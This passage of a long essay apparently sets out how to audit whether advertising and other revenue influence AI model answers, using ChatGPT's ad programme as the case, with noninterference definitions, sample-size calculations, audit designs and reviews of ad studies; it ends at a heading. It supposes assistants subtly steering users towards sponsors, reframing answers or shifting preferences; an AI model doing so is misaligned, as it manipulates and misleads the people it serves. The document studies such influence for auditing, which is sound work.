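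Reuter and Zitzewitz used printed pages that carried both the articles and the advertising, were the same for every subscriber, and stayed in libraries for years, so they didn't need an insider or the publisher's permission. An assistant's answer usually appears on one person's screen, so somebody has to collect many answers before making a similar comparison.

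## How to turn the promise into claims that can be tested

Before collecting any answers, an auditor has to decide what would count as a breach. OpenAI's sentence "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you" does not settle this, and taken literally it is false. OpenAI gives people who turn ads off on the Free plan fewer messages and tools, so someone who accepts ads can get answers that someone who declines them cannot. An auditor who tested the sentence as written would have to report a failure, even though hardly anyone would object to this arrangement, since the ads pay for the computing.

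The word "ads" is no clearer. In December 2025, OpenAI drew criticism for app suggestions in ChatGPT that looked like advertising, and denied that it was testing ads. Markey (2026), a US senator from Massachusetts, mentioned the denial in a letter to OpenAI the next month. "Answers" could mean only the text, or it could also include product cards, sources, suggested questions and purchases the assistant makes for its user.

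OpenAI has also made the promise in stronger and weaker forms. When it announced that ads would expand to Canada, Australia and New Zealand, OpenAI (2026) wrote that ChatGPT's answers "remain independent and unbiased". That is too broad to check, since a model may favour a famous brand simply because its training text mentions that brand more often. The help page's statement that advertisers cannot "shape, rank, or alter" responses is much narrower. It covers only what advertisers can do, and would still be true if OpenAI favoured them on its own initiative. Similarly, the car makers whose recalls got less coverage in American newspapers presumably could not edit those papers.

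Most users probably take the promise to mean that revenue does not shape responses. To test that, a checker has to divide it up.

### Four places where money could enter

The narrowest claim is that, for a given model and conversation, the ads on sale at that moment do not change what the model writes. OpenAI's statement that ads run on separate systems, if accurate, supports this claim.

A claim about selection covers what the assistant consults before it writes: web pages, product listings, and tools (outside services it can call). A model with no commercial leaning of its own will still favour a sponsor if its search returns only the sponsor's pages. Qiu and Mei point out that users would not notice, because the reply reads like any other, and that outside auditors usually cannot see the search index or ranking scores.

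The company also designs the parts of the product that surround the model. It writes the standing instructions, decides what the assistant remembers and whether a reply ends with a suggested question, and chooses which changes to release. Suppose a team tries two versions of the standing instructions and keeps the one whose conversations earn more from ads. Ad revenue then shapes every answer the model gives, even though the model receives no ad data. A claim about design therefore has to cover launch metrics, the numbers a company uses to decide whether to release a change.

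The last claim is about later training. A training signal is any data or score that the company uses to change a model, such as users' ratings. If the company used clicks on ads, or anything that closely tracks them, as a training signal, the next model could learn to steer conversations towards subjects that lead to more ad clicks.

A company can keep one of these claims and break another, so evidence for one should not count towards the rest.

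### Noninterference

In computer security, noninterference is an exact way of stating that one thing does not affect another. Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced it in *Security Policies and Security Models* (1982) for computers that many people share. A group of users does not interfere with another user if, for any sequence of commands, that user would see exactly the same output if the group's commands were deleted and only the rest were run.

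For an assistant, the commands to delete are the commercial inputs, such as bids, fees and contracts. Let *a*(*q*, *r*, *k*) be the answer to a conversation *q* when the software's random choices are *r* and the commercial inputs are *k*. Noninterference means that

*a*(*q*, *r*, *k*) = *a*(*q*, *r*, *k*′)

for every conversation, every set of random choices and every pair of commercial inputs *k* and *k*′. The random choices have to be the same on both sides, because otherwise two answers could differ by chance.

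A tester can refute the claim with a single pair of answers that breaks the equation, but can't prove it with matching pairs, because they can't cover every possible conversation. Proof has to come from how the company built the system. If nothing commercial can reach the software that produces the answer, the equation holds automatically.

Applying the definition to ChatGPT requires care in two cases. A user who sees a mattress ad may then ask about that mattress, and the assistant should answer. The ad has affected the conversation through the user, which is why the equation compares answers to the same conversation. The "Ask ChatGPT" menu item, which passes an ad to the model at the user's request, needs an explicit exception. The advertiser wrote the ad, and the model can hardly discuss it without relying on its content, although OpenAI states that advertisers do not influence responses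 about ads shared this way.

Timing is a bigger problem. If last year's training rewarded mentions of sponsors, the model will favour them with or without today's bids, so the equation will hold despite the bias. A claim of noninterference is therefore incomplete unless it states which commercial inputs it covers and from what date. Testing the training claim in the same way would require removing the commercial data and retraining the model, which is expensive for a large model.

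### Measuring the size of an influence

Noninterference is all or nothing, so it cannot distinguish a trivial breach from a serious one. Qiu and Mei measure the size of the causal effect as the probability that the assistant recommends a product with the commercial intervention in place, minus the probability without it. The "do" in their formula means that somebody deliberately sets the condition, as in an experiment, rather than just observing it. Under noninterference the difference is zero for every product. But a difference of zero for one product does not establish noninterference, because the intervention may have helped another product or changed how the answer described them both.

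Suppose someone asks an assistant how to keep fit over the winter. Without commercial intervention, the assistant recommends buying a treadmill in 20% of its answers and names a particular brand in half of those, so the brand appears in 10% of answers. The manufacturer then pays for treadmills to come up more often. The assistant now recommends one in 40% of its answers and still names the brand in half of those, so the brand appears in 20%. The influence is 0.20 − 0.10, or ten percentage points.

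A tester who instead asked "Which treadmill should I buy?" might well find the brand in half of the answers both with and without the payment, and would measure no influence. Both measurements are correct. They differ because the payment changed what kind of thing the assistant recommended, and the second question already specified a treadmill. A claim that names only "product recommendations" could therefore pass a test even though the manufacturer got everything it paid for.

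The measure also depends on the baseline the tester chooses. Comparing the same model with ads on and off tests the claim about the single answer, but testing the claim about training requires a model that never had the commercial training, which may not exist. The ads-on and ads-off comparison can also mislead. OpenAI tells users that switching to the ads-free version of the Free plan does not change how ChatGPT answers, but that version may lack some tools, so a difference between the two could come from the missing tools rather than from advertisers' influence.

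An outside tester also can't show exact equality. At best, with enough answers and a suitable statistical test, the tester can conclude that any influence is smaller than some margin. The claim should include that margin before testing begins.

### What kind of change to look for

The four claims concern where money could influence an assistant. A tester also needs to know what effects that influence might have. Qiu and Mei sort the possible effects into four tiers and expect each tier to be harder to detect than the one before.

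In the first tier, the assistant mentions a product, for example by naming a brand of running shoe or writing code that relies on one company's paid service. Software can search answers for names, and Qiu and Mei cite a trained detector that found inserted ads with high accuracy. People do worse. In one experiment Qiu and Mei cite, 49% of users could not detect ads woven into a chatbot's replies. After finding a name, the tester still has to establish what the assistant would have recommended in its place.

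The second tier is framing, as in the treadmill example. An assistant might answer a question about constant tiredness by discussing vitamin deficiencies more than habits, which would benefit companies that sell supplements. A reply about retirement savings might slightly favour actively managed funds over index funds. Neither answer has to name a product or contain a false sentence, so a tester has nothing to search for or label and has to compare many answers with a baseline. Even then, a difference in emphasis between two models may be an ordinary quirk, and the usual measures of answer quality detect false statements, not missing alternatives.

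Experiments give good evidence that this kind of framing is possible. In one that Qiu and Mei cite, doctored web pages made Microsoft's Bing 2.5 times as likely to recommend a particular camera. In another, articles written by a language model changed readers' views on policy through emphasis, with the facts held constant. But outsiders doctored the web pages, and neither experiment is evidence that an AI company has sold framing to anyone.

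Redirection, the third tier, changes what the user or the assistant does next. The sponsored follow-up questions that Perplexity has since dropped are one of the few examples to have reached the public. The effect can be stronger when the assistant acts as an agent, carrying out a task by itself. If it searches for a hotel on Expedia and never opens Booking.com, it can't find a hotel listed only on Booking.com, whereas a search engine that favoured Expedia would still have shown both sites. Comparing the text of answers is not enough to detect this, because the reply may describe the hotels it found fairly. The tester also needs a log of the tools the assistant used and an estimate of what the user would otherwise have done. Even with the log, it can be hard to tell a commercial motive from a helpful one. For example, advice to read reviews before buying is sensible, but it also sends customers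 to review sites.

In the fourth tier, the assistant gradually changes what the user wants. Over several months it might keep treating one brand as the sensible choice, or save a note that the user likes that brand. Each conversation looks normal, but eventually the user does prefer the brand, and an assistant that recommends it is only respecting the user's wishes. The causal measure will miss this influence if the tester takes the user's present preferences as given, because the influence has already changed them. To detect it, someone would have to follow similar groups of people for months, with only one group exposed to the commercial intervention, and keep their conversations private. Qiu and Mei found little direct evidence of such commercial shaping in products on the market, though experiments have shown that biased language models can shift people's opinions.

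The order is only a rough guide. Qiu and Mei acknowledge that a branded object in a generated picture can be harder to spot than a slanted paragraph. A single answer can also name a product, praise its category and suggest where to buy it, and a tester who searches for brand names would catch only the product's name.

### Payments that are not ads

A company can earn money from a recommendation without selling an ad, as OpenAI did before it had any advertisers. In September 2025 it launched Instant Checkout, which let American users buy from Etsy sellers inside ChatGPT and charged the sellers a small fee on each completed purchase. OpenAI's *Buy it in ChatGPT* (2025) said that the fee did not influence product results and that items with Instant Checkout got no preference in them. It also said that when several merchants sold the same product, ChatGPT ranked them by price, availability, quality,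 whether the merchant was the primary seller, and "whether Instant Checkout is enabled".

These statements are compatible, because choosing a lamp is a different step from choosing who sells it. But if two shops offered the same lamp at the same price and only one had enabled Instant Checkout, that shop could rank higher, and it would also be the one paying OpenAI. OpenAI's stated reason was the user's experience, and buying without leaving the chat is more convenient. The ranking formula may never have included the fee, but sellers who paid it could still rank higher because the fee came with the feature. To separate the effect of the fee from that of the feature, OpenAI would have had to keep the checkout button, set the fee to zero, and see whether it still wanted to rank those sellers higher.

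The arrangement did not last. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (2026) announced that the first version of Instant Checkout had not been flexible enough, and that merchants could use their own checkouts while OpenAI focused on helping people find products. TechInformed's *OpenAI refocuses ChatGPT shopping on discovery* noted that OpenAI's documentation still offered Instant Checkout to approved partners. By November, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Shifts ChatGPT Business Push to Discovery After Discontinuing Checkout Initiative* (2026) described it as discontinued.

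Other commercial ties have taken its place. Large retailers such as Target and Best Buy now send OpenAI their product data and promotions so that ChatGPT can represent their catalogues fully. Verified firms can manage their own profiles, and some can have a "Business Agent" answer customers' questions. None of this requires payment for placement, and better product data can improve an answer. But the data may also give retailers that cooperate with OpenAI an advantage over those that don't, and a promise about ads does not rule that out.

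On November 13, 2026, OpenAI launched a payment service for agents (*Introducing ChatGPT Wallet*, 2026). It began with American subscribers to the Pro plan, who must authorise each purchase. Chaya Nayak, who leads OpenAI's work on monetisation and payments, called it the next step after helping people find products (Inquisitr, *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users*, 2026). OpenAI takes no share of the purchases "to start", according to a CNBC report cited in Owen's *What ChatGPT Wallet means for OpenAI's revenue* (2026). If it later introduces a fee, it will have a financial interest in what agents buy for people on a plan that has no ads. A checker who looked only at advertising would have no reason to examine that plan.

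Content partnerships, in which an AI company may pay a publisher for the right to use its articles, raise a similar problem. The publisher is not an advertiser, but the company might favour sources it has already paid for. The contract could also require the assistant to display the publisher's work prominently, and a checker has to read the contract to find out whether it does.

Promises to carry no ads also leave some commercial interests uncovered. According to Qiu and Mei's summary, Anthropic rules out "third-party" product placements, which does not cover Anthropic's own products. If a user asks which AI model to use for a programming job and Claude recommends a Claude model, the recommendation does not break the promise as worded, even if Anthropic trained Claude to prefer Anthropic's products. Similarly, Perplexity says that advertisers cannot pay to appear among related products,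 but that statement does not cover whether Perplexity earns anything when a user buys one, or whether such earnings affect the ranking.

To close these gaps, the company would have to extend its separation promise to any payment or expected revenue and list the kinds covered: advertising, commissions, checkout fees, partnerships and sales of its own products. It should also state whether the promise covers sellers who plant persuasive text on the web, since the company may earn nothing from them.

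### Senator Markey's question

On January 22, 2026, six days after OpenAI announced its plans for advertising, Senator Markey sent questions to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Snap and xAI, with a deadline of February 12 (Senator Markey's office, 2026). He asked whether OpenAI had made, or was planning, commercial agreements "for advertising purposes" whose terms would "influence how ChatGPT is trained or recommends products or services". That question is a better model for a testable claim than anything in the companies' own promises.

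An auditor can ask to see an agreement, and a single contract could disprove a company's "no". The question covers both past and planned deals and separates training from recommendations, so a company could not answer it by describing how its ad system works today.

The wording still has gaps. The phrase "for advertising purposes" might not cover commissions or content partnerships. In a later question Markey dropped that phrase and asked OpenAI to rule out agreements that would influence training to steer users towards particular products "without clear disclosure". That wording would permit such a deal if the company disclosed it. Both questions also cover only agreements, so they would miss a company that decided on its own to train its model to favour profitable subjects. A stricter version would ask whether any payment or measure of revenue had affected the training data, the ratings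 or the decision to release any model available to users since a given date.

None of the seven companies appears to have published a reply. Senator Markey's office summarized the letters when it later announced a bill on chatbots and minors, but mentioned no replies. OpenAI still does not mention training on its help page about ads.

The letters were only requests, but state attorneys general have since issued a subpoena, which can compel a company to produce contracts and internal records. HNGN's *A coalition of state attorneys general is investigating OpenAI over ChatGPT* (2026) reports that New York served it on OpenAI in June on behalf of a coalition of states, seeking records on advertising, user data and the protection of minors. OpenAI said it was cooperating. Investigators do not necessarily publish the records they receive.

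### The claims and their evidence

The table below restates the separation promise as six claims. In the table, "commercial interest" means any payment or expected revenue, whether or not anyone calls it advertising. Each claim also needs a model version, a country, a date and, where a tester compares answers, a margin.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Access required | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
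| **Single answer:** with the same model and conversation, no current commercial interest changes what the model writes | Matched answers with and without the interest; a full list of what the model receives | User accounts for the answers; code and logs for the list | A repeatable difference that only the commercial interest explains |
| **Selection:** no commercial interest affects which pages, products, sellers or tools the assistant uses | All ranking factors; rankings run again with fees set to zero | Search and ranking code; logs of tool use | A seller or tool that moves up when only the fee changes |
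| **Design:** nobody chooses instructions, memory rules, suggested questions or releases because the resulting answers earn more | Launch metrics; results of product experiments; records of release decisions | Internal documents and interviews with staff | A change to answers that the company released because it raised revenue |
| **Later training:** no training signal rewards revenue or favours a sponsor | A complete list of training data and signals; tests of the finished model | Training records, reward models (which score answers during training) and the model itself | Ad clicks, sales or sponsors' names used to score answers; a learned preference for sponsors that traces back to training |
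| **Other payments:** the company has disclosed every kind of payment that depends on what the assistant recommends | Contracts; revenue broken down by source | Legal and financial records | An undisclosed commission, or a contract that promises prominence |
| **Own products:** the assistant treats the company's products as it would a rival's with the same merits | Answers to questions in which the tester swaps the names of the products; instructions and training material about them | User accounts for the answers; internal documents for the cause | A preference that follows the company's name when the products' described merits stay the same |

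## How to test answers from outside the company

Anyone can open a ChatGPT account and collect answers, so outsiders can test part of OpenAI's promise without its cooperation. They are best placed to test the narrowest claim, that current commercial interests do not change what a given model writes in a given conversation. They can collect answers with and without a commercial interest present, keep everything else as constant as they can, and see whether the answers differ.

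### Collecting the answers

A tester should choose the brands, the prompts and the acceptable margin before collecting answers. The brands should come from ads shown on an earlier day, because the ad system reads the assistant's reply before it picks an ad. Suppose ChatGPT names Hilton in 20% of its answers about Washington hotels, with or without advertising, and the ad system shows a Hilton ad only under answers that already name Hilton. A tester who looks only at answers with a Hilton ad will find Hilton in all of them, compared with 20% of the answers from ad-free accounts, even though advertising has not affected the answers. The tester should therefore compare all the answers from accounts with ads to all the answers from accounts without them, whether or not an ad appeared under a given answer.

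The prompts should include open questions as well as requests for a specific product, or they will miss influence like that in the treadmill example. They should also resemble what people type. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of AI product recommendations, notes that most earlier research used questions that the researchers had written and sent through an API, the interface that lets software query a model directly. Testing through an API may leave out the standing instructions and other features of the consumer app, which is the product OpenAI's promise covers.

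"Sock puppets" are accounts that researchers run while posing as ordinary users. *From Scroll to Sale* (2026), a study of advertising on TikTok, used accounts created by hand with different names and dates of birth, and software that scrolled through the feed and recorded what appeared. The researchers varied the accounts to learn who gets which ads. A test of whether ads influence an assistant's answers needs accounts that are alike in age, neighbourhood, language, device and history, and that differ only in the ads.

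Answers also change with time and place. *The Popular Get More Popular* (2026), an audit of brand bias in AI search, controlled for this by asking only Italian questions, from Rome, at a single point in time. A tester comparing two groups of accounts should put each question to both at about the same moment, in a new chat with memory switched off. Each group should contain dozens of accounts, because companies try out product changes on some of their users, and with one account per group, a difference could mean only that one of them was in such a trial. The tester can also split the ad-free accounts in half and compare the halves. If they differ by more than chance allows, something other than advertising is affecting the answers.

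The tester saves the full text of every answer, its sources, any product cards, suggested questions or ads, the time and the name of the model. Screenshots are worth keeping because labels vary. Snyder, in *Advertising in AI Chatbots*, shows a Volkswagen ad from May 2026 with a link beneath it explaining ads and personalisation, and a Hilton ad without that link.

The tester then scores each answer for brand mentions, rank and tone. Software can find the mentions if its search list includes product names and common abbreviations. For rank, the tester records the brand's position in any list and whether the assistant picks it as the best choice, since being the only phone recommended is worth more than being eighth of ten. Human raters or another language model must judge tone, without knowing which account an answer came from. At least two raters should score a sample independently to check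 that they agree on what counts as warm or lukewarm. The tester can also record whether the answer recommends buying anything at all and which cheaper options it includes, which gives some chance of noticing a slant in answers that don't mention the sponsor.

### How many answers a test needs

An assistant's wording is partly random, so two groups of answers will differ a little even if commercial interests have no influence. Suppose a brand appears in 20% of answers when there is no advertising. The table shows how many independent answers a tester needs in each group for a test with the usual 5% significance level (it raises a false alarm 5% of the time when there is no influence) and 80% power (it detects an influence of the stated size 80% of the time).

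| What the tester wants to do | Answers per group |
|---|---|
| Detect a rise from 20% to 25% | about 1,100 |
| Detect a rise from 20% to 22% | about 6,500 |
| Detect a rise from 20% to 21% | about 25,600 |
| Show that any difference is smaller than 2 points, when there is in fact none | about 6,850 |

The figures for detecting a rise from *p*₁ to *p*₂ come from a standard approximation,

*n* ≈ 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²,

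where 7.85 reflects the chosen significance and power. For a rise to 22%, this is 7.85 × (0.160 + 0.172) / 0.0004, or about 6,500. The difference is squared in the denominator, so detecting an influence half as large takes about four times as many answers.

Small tests are too easy to pass. With 300 answers per group, a tester would miss a real two-point rise about nine times in ten, and could then truthfully report finding no significant difference. A company could make that result likely by commissioning a small enough test.

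An equivalence test avoids this by assuming that the difference is at least as large as the margin and requiring the tester to collect enough evidence to rule that out. The tester calculates a 90% confidence interval for the difference and accepts equivalence only if the whole interval lies within the margin. If a brand appears in 20.4% of 6,850 answers with ads and 20.0% of 6,850 without, the interval runs from about −0.7 to +1.5 points, which is inside a two-point margin. With 300 answers per group and the same percentages, it would run from about −5 to +6 points, and the result would be inconclusive.

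The margin has to be set according to how often the brand is normally mentioned. A margin of two percentage points is only a tenth of a 20% mention rate, but it would allow a brand that normally appears in 1% of answers to triple its mentions.

#### Repeated questions

The figures in the table assume independent answers, which a tester doesn't get by asking the same question many times. An assistant may name a certain brand nearly every time it is asked about marathon shoes, and may never name it when asked about hiking boots. A tester who repeats either question learns little about the answers to other questions.

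Suppose a tester asks 100 questions on accounts with ads and a different 100 on accounts without, repeating each question 65 times. Each group then has 6,500 answers. If differences between questions account for 30% of the variation in whether a brand appears, statisticians divide 6,500 by 1 + (65 − 1) × 0.3, which is 20.2, so each group's answers provide only as much information as about 320 independent ones.

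Pairing, which means asking both groups the same questions, solves most of this problem because the differences between questions cancel out, leaving only the variation among answers to the same question. In this example, about 4,550 answers per group would then be enough to detect a two-point rise, compared with 6,500 in the table, provided the influence is similar on every question. If the influence is concentrated in a few questions, adding new questions works better than repeating the same ones.

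*CHO-Bench* (Zhang, Fei and Xiao, 2026) uses an especially well-controlled form of pairing to study how an advertiser's description of its product affects the ranking of its ad. It runs each ranking twice with the same question and competing ads, changing only the description. This was possible because the researchers ran the ranking software themselves. An outsider testing ChatGPT can't hold its random choices or web search results constant, and can only match the question, the time and the type of account.

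#### Many brands

A tester who checks 200 brands separately at 5% significance should expect about ten false alarms even if advertising has no influence on the assistant's answers about any of them, so a newspaper that printed those names would be accusing the companies falsely.

The simplest correction is to require stronger evidence for each brand by dividing the 5% threshold by 200. Detecting a two-point rise then takes about 16,800 answers per group instead of 6,500. It usually takes fewer answers to keep the original threshold and retest only the brands flagged in the first test, using fresh answers. This would reduce the expected number of false alarms from ten to 0.5.

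A tester can also check whether the 200 advertisers appear more often, on average, in accounts with ads. This is a good way to detect a general policy of favouring advertisers, but a poor way to detect a secret arrangement with one of them. If one brand gained ten points and the others gained nothing, the average would rise by only 0.05 points.

Equivalence tests have the opposite problem. With 6,850 answers per group, a brand that advertising didn't influence has an 80% chance of passing, so even if all 200 brands were uninfluenced, about 40 would fail by chance. A tester should report any brand that fails as undecided, not as influenced by advertising.

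### Accounts with ads against accounts without them

The most obvious test is to compare answers from a free account with answers from a paid one. Search Engine Land reported that the marketer Glenn Gabe saw ads on mobile but none on accounts with the paid Plus plan. But paying customers can also get different models, tools and limits, any of which might change which brands an answer mentions.

OpenAI's ad-free option on the Free plan makes a better comparison. The tester opens a set of similar free accounts and turns ads off in some of them, chosen by coin toss. Turning ads off also removes some tools and lowers message limits, which can still affect the comparison, so the prompts should need no special tools. The tester should also track mentions of brands that don't advertise. If the missing tools explain a difference between the accounts, mentions of those brands will probably change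 too, but if the assistant favours advertisers, only mentions of advertisers should rise in the accounts with ads.

An account that is eligible for ads may not be getting any. OpenAI told AdExchanger in February 2026 that only some eligible users were in the initial test (*I Asked ChatGPT Where My Ads Were*). Many conversations still carry no ad, which can make an influence harder to detect. If an assistant favoured sponsors by four percentage points, but only in the quarter of conversations that carried ads, the overall rise would be one point. Detecting it would take about 25,600 answers per group, compared with about 1,700 for a four-point rise. Selecting only the answers with ads would bring back the Hilton problem, but the tester can instead choose subjects in which ads were common on an earlier day. Video games are a candidate, since ads appeared in 47% of conversations about them in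 data on US desktop users reported in September (Southern, 2026, *ChatGPT Ads Appeared In 47% Of Video Gaming Chats, Data Shows*).

### Before and after a campaign

Testers can also follow a brand over time to see whether ChatGPT mentions it more often once it starts advertising. This doesn't require ad-free accounts, but testers do need to know when the campaign began. Writesonic (2026), a marketing software company, runs a public tracker of the advertisers it has seen in ChatGPT. The tracker may not record an advertiser until some days after its campaign starts. A public ad repository like those EU law requires the largest platforms to keep would give more reliable dates.

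The weakness of this design is that many other things change over the same weeks. Seer Interactive's *ChatGPT Changed Their Algorithm 46 Days Before Announcing Ads* describes a shift in how often brands appeared in ChatGPT, beginning on December 1, 2025. Seer, a marketing agency, called this a "smoking gun", but OpenAI showed no ads until ten weeks later. Preparation for advertising could explain the shift, but so could an ordinary update to the model or its search, and the timing alone isn't enough to distinguish them. The ad business also keeps changing. Southern's (2026) *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI changed its rules on which ads it accepts four times between March and August 2026.

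A tester can control for changes that affect every brand by also tracking similar brands that did not start advertising. If the advertiser's figure rises from 20% to 26% and the others' rise from 20% to 24%, the campaign can account for at most two points of the increase. Because the other brands' figures also vary by chance, the comparison requires roughly twice as many answers at each date, or about 13,000 to detect a two-point difference.

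This still doesn't account for events that affect only the advertiser. Companies tend to advertise when they launch a product, which is also when reviewers write about it. An assistant that searches the web will find those reviews and rightly mention the product more often.

### Advertisers against similar companies

A tester can also compare advertisers with similar companies that don't advertise, using answers from a single date. Popularity is the main difficulty, as it was for the economists who studied newspapers and magazines, because well-known brands tend to advertise more and to appear more often in a model's training text. *The Popular Get More Popular* proposes that future audits compare an assistant's recommendations with an independent inventory of products matched for price and specification. That would help, although two running shoes can match on both even when one has a far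 better reputation among runners.

In some markets, there may be no suitable non-advertiser to compare with an advertiser. In *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries*, Deda (2026) analysed 50,006 prompts collected by SE Ranking, a search marketing company, and found that Booking.com had placed 63% of the travel ads and the grocery service Hungryroot 80% of the food and drink ads. It would be hard to find a travel site as large as Booking.com that has never bought an ad in ChatGPT.

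A company may also buy ads because ChatGPT seldom mentions it. Comparing it with rivals that ChatGPT mentions more often would then understate any help it got from advertising. Putting the same questions to an assistant that sells no ads, such as Claude, can partly correct for this. If Claude favours ChatGPT's advertisers over similar companies as much as ChatGPT does, popularity is a more likely explanation than advertising. If only ChatGPT favours them, the result deserves investigation, though different training data could also explain it.

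### Campaigns that the auditor switches on and off

The best outside test is an experiment in which the auditor buys ads, randomly chooses which weeks they run, and collects the assistant's answers throughout. Because the schedule is random, product launches, model updates and a brand's popularity affect the weeks with ads and the weeks without them equally on average.

Buying ChatGPT ads is not hard or very expensive. The news outlet 404 Media ran its own in October, and Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Ad Targeting by Email and Phone Number* (2026) quotes the outlet's description of a possible advertiser as "a big business or essentially a random person". SE Ranking's ChatGPT campaigns drew more than 97,000 views and 1,263 clicks in about two weeks. Rijo (2026) reports in *ChatGPT ad visits earn shops $0.89 against $2.45 for Google search ads* that one known account paid $1.72 a click. At that price,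 SE Ranking's clicks would cost about $2,200.

The auditor needs a brand that ChatGPT already mentions fairly often, because a newly invented one has no reputation for the assistant to exaggerate. In practice, this means recruiting established companies that already advertise and will let the auditor decide when their ads run. Large companies are especially valuable because any special treatment from OpenAI would more likely go to a customer spending millions than to an auditor spending $2,200.

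The number of switches matters as well as the number of answers. With six weeks, three of them with ads, there are 20 possible schedules. The brand therefore has a one-in-20 chance of doing best in exactly the three weeks with ads by luck, however many thousands of answers the auditor collects each week. With 12 weeks, six of them with ads, there are 924 possible schedules, so the same match would be much stronger evidence.

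Switching a campaign on does not guarantee that it will run. Deda reports that two of SE Ranking's eight ad groups received around half of all views, while some others got very little traffic. Advertisers can't see which conversations their ads appeared in, so the auditor has to use test accounts to confirm that the ads are running. The auditor should also discard data from the first few days after each switch, since effects of the previous period may linger.

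OpenAI lets advertisers upload lists of users, but according to Bot Mutiny a list needs at least 25,000 matched users before an advertiser can target the people on it. Shorter lists can only exclude people. An auditor therefore can't target a few dozen test accounts, but could exclude a random half of them from a campaign and compare the answers the two halves get while it runs. Because both halves would be tested at the same time, differences between weeks wouldn't affect the comparison. This test would detect only influence that depends on whether a particular user can get the ad. To see whether being an advertiser helps a company in everybody's answers, the auditor would still need to switch the whole campaign on and off.

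### What researchers have measured in ChatGPT

Several groups have collected ChatGPT ads on a large scale. The studies described here measured which ads appeared, how often and for whom, but not whether the ads influenced the answers.

The most careful study is *The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads*, which Emma Lurie, Ro Encarnación, Sorelle Friedler and Danaë Metaxa published on August 5, 2026. Communicate Online describes it in *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them*. The researchers built 91 accounts to represent people from neighbourhoods with different incomes and racial or ethnic make-up. They used 335 prompts in more than 127,000 conversations with ChatGPT and recorded 3,602 ads from 191 advertisers, so fewer than 3% of the conversations produced an ad.

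Accounts from poorer neighbourhoods got more ads. The odds of seeing an ad were about 2% lower for each extra $1,000 in the neighbourhood's median household income, so an account from a neighbourhood $10,000 richer had odds about 18% lower. The researchers found no significant relationship with race, but cautioned that their sample was too small to be sure. They don't know why income mattered, and the result does not show that OpenAI set out to target poorer people. In October, Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa (2026) returned to the question of who sees the ads with a Brookings Institution article, *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT*.

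Lurie and her co-authors also observed that the ads were clearly separate from the text of the replies. That supports OpenAI's promise to keep ads separate, but it does not show whether advertising affected what the replies said. The income result matters to anyone planning a test of influence, because two groups of accounts from different neighbourhoods could receive different amounts of advertising before the test begins.

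For Wired's *I Asked ChatGPT 500 Questions* (March 2026), a reporter put 500 questions to the ChatGPT mobile app over a week. About one in five of the questions that opened a new conversation triggered an ad, and the ads matched the question's general topic. Wired called these "rough tests", and they had no ad-free account for comparison. In June, *ChatGPT Shows an Ad in 1 in 8 Responses* (Robinson, 2026) reported ads on about 13% of more than 400,000 responses that the marketing company Evertune had reviewed.

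These rates depend heavily on the prompts and the date. In Evertune's review, prompts about games had the lowest rate of any category, 6.7%. Three months later, Southern found a rate of 47% for conversations about video games. The samples are too different to tell how much of the increase was real, but a tester should not rely on an old rate when planning a new study.

SE Ranking's study comes closest to testing for influence, because it recorded the answers along with the ads. On July 23, 2026, the company ran its 50,006 commercial prompts through ChatGPT in the United States, and 12,974 of them, or 26%, returned an ad. The answer above the ad named the advertiser in 4.44% of cases and cited its website as a source in 3.63%. Deda tells advertisers not to expect buying ads to make them more visible in the answers.

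That advice may be right, but the figures don't establish it, because nobody knows how often the answers would have named the same companies without advertising. If the figure would have been 3%, advertising raised their mentions by almost half, but if it would have been 4.44%, advertising had no effect. A much higher overlap would have been just as hard to interpret, as in the Hilton example.

SE Ranking could have tested for influence by choosing one likely advertiser for each prompt beforehand, then running every prompt on both ad-supported and ad-free accounts on the same day. With 50,000 answers from each type of account and a mention rate of around 4%, it could have detected an overall rise of less than half a percentage point. The company evidently can collect that many answers.

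About 14% of the ads in Deda's data were no closer in meaning to their own prompt than to one picked at random. For example, ChatGPT showed an ad for the clothing retailer Quince under a question about dating apps for a serious relationship. If an answer about dating apps also recommended Quince, relevance would be a poor explanation. A tester could also easily search for such answers, but they are probably rare even if advertisers do have influence, so finding none would prove little.

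### Preferences that every account shares

Comparing accounts cannot reveal a preference the model learned in training, because it affects the answers to every account. If training had raised a brand's mention rate from 20% to 30% for every account, the comparison would probably still pass an equivalence test with a two-point margin. Collecting ten times as many answers would only make the tester more confident that the accounts were treated alike. A reader could easily mistake that result for evidence that the model had no commercial bias.

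Switching ad campaigns on and off at random also fails to detect commercial bias from training, because stopping an ad does not retrain the model. If every account received the same standing instructions, neither test would detect that OpenAI had chosen them because they brought in more revenue.

A before-and-after comparison could detect a trained preference, but the change would appear when OpenAI released the new model, possibly months after the campaign began, and alongside the model's other changes. Comparing advertisers with similar companies could also detect it, since that comparison doesn't depend on differences between accounts. But a preference that came from payments would look much like one that came from popularity.

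Testers are more likely to detect commercial influence if they record an assistant's answers before its company starts selling ads. They can still do this for Claude, but for ChatGPT they would need suitable recordings that somebody kept from 2025. If a later model became more favorable to companies that went on to buy ads, but not to similar companies that didn't, investigators would have a good reason to demand the training records, which they would still need to find out whether revenue caused the change.

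## How to test what a model does when it can see a sponsor

OpenAI says that ChatGPT cannot, by default, see the ads on a user's screen. This separation matters mainly if language models favor sponsors they can see, which researchers can test through an API. They write everything the model receives, namely the standing instructions, the customer's question and the products on offer. They mention a sponsor in some trials and not in others, keep the rest identical, and compare how often the model recommends the sponsor's product. Outsiders who test ChatGPT through ordinary accounts can only approximate this comparison.

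The sponsor's message can be an instruction or an ad. The operator, the company that runs the service, can tell the model in its standing instructions to favour a brand. An ad only describes a product, and a model could in principle treat it as irrelevant, so a test with instructions doesn't show how the model would respond to ads. In either case, researchers should pick the sponsor at random so that a brand's popularity doesn't distort the result.

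### A flight to Mumbai

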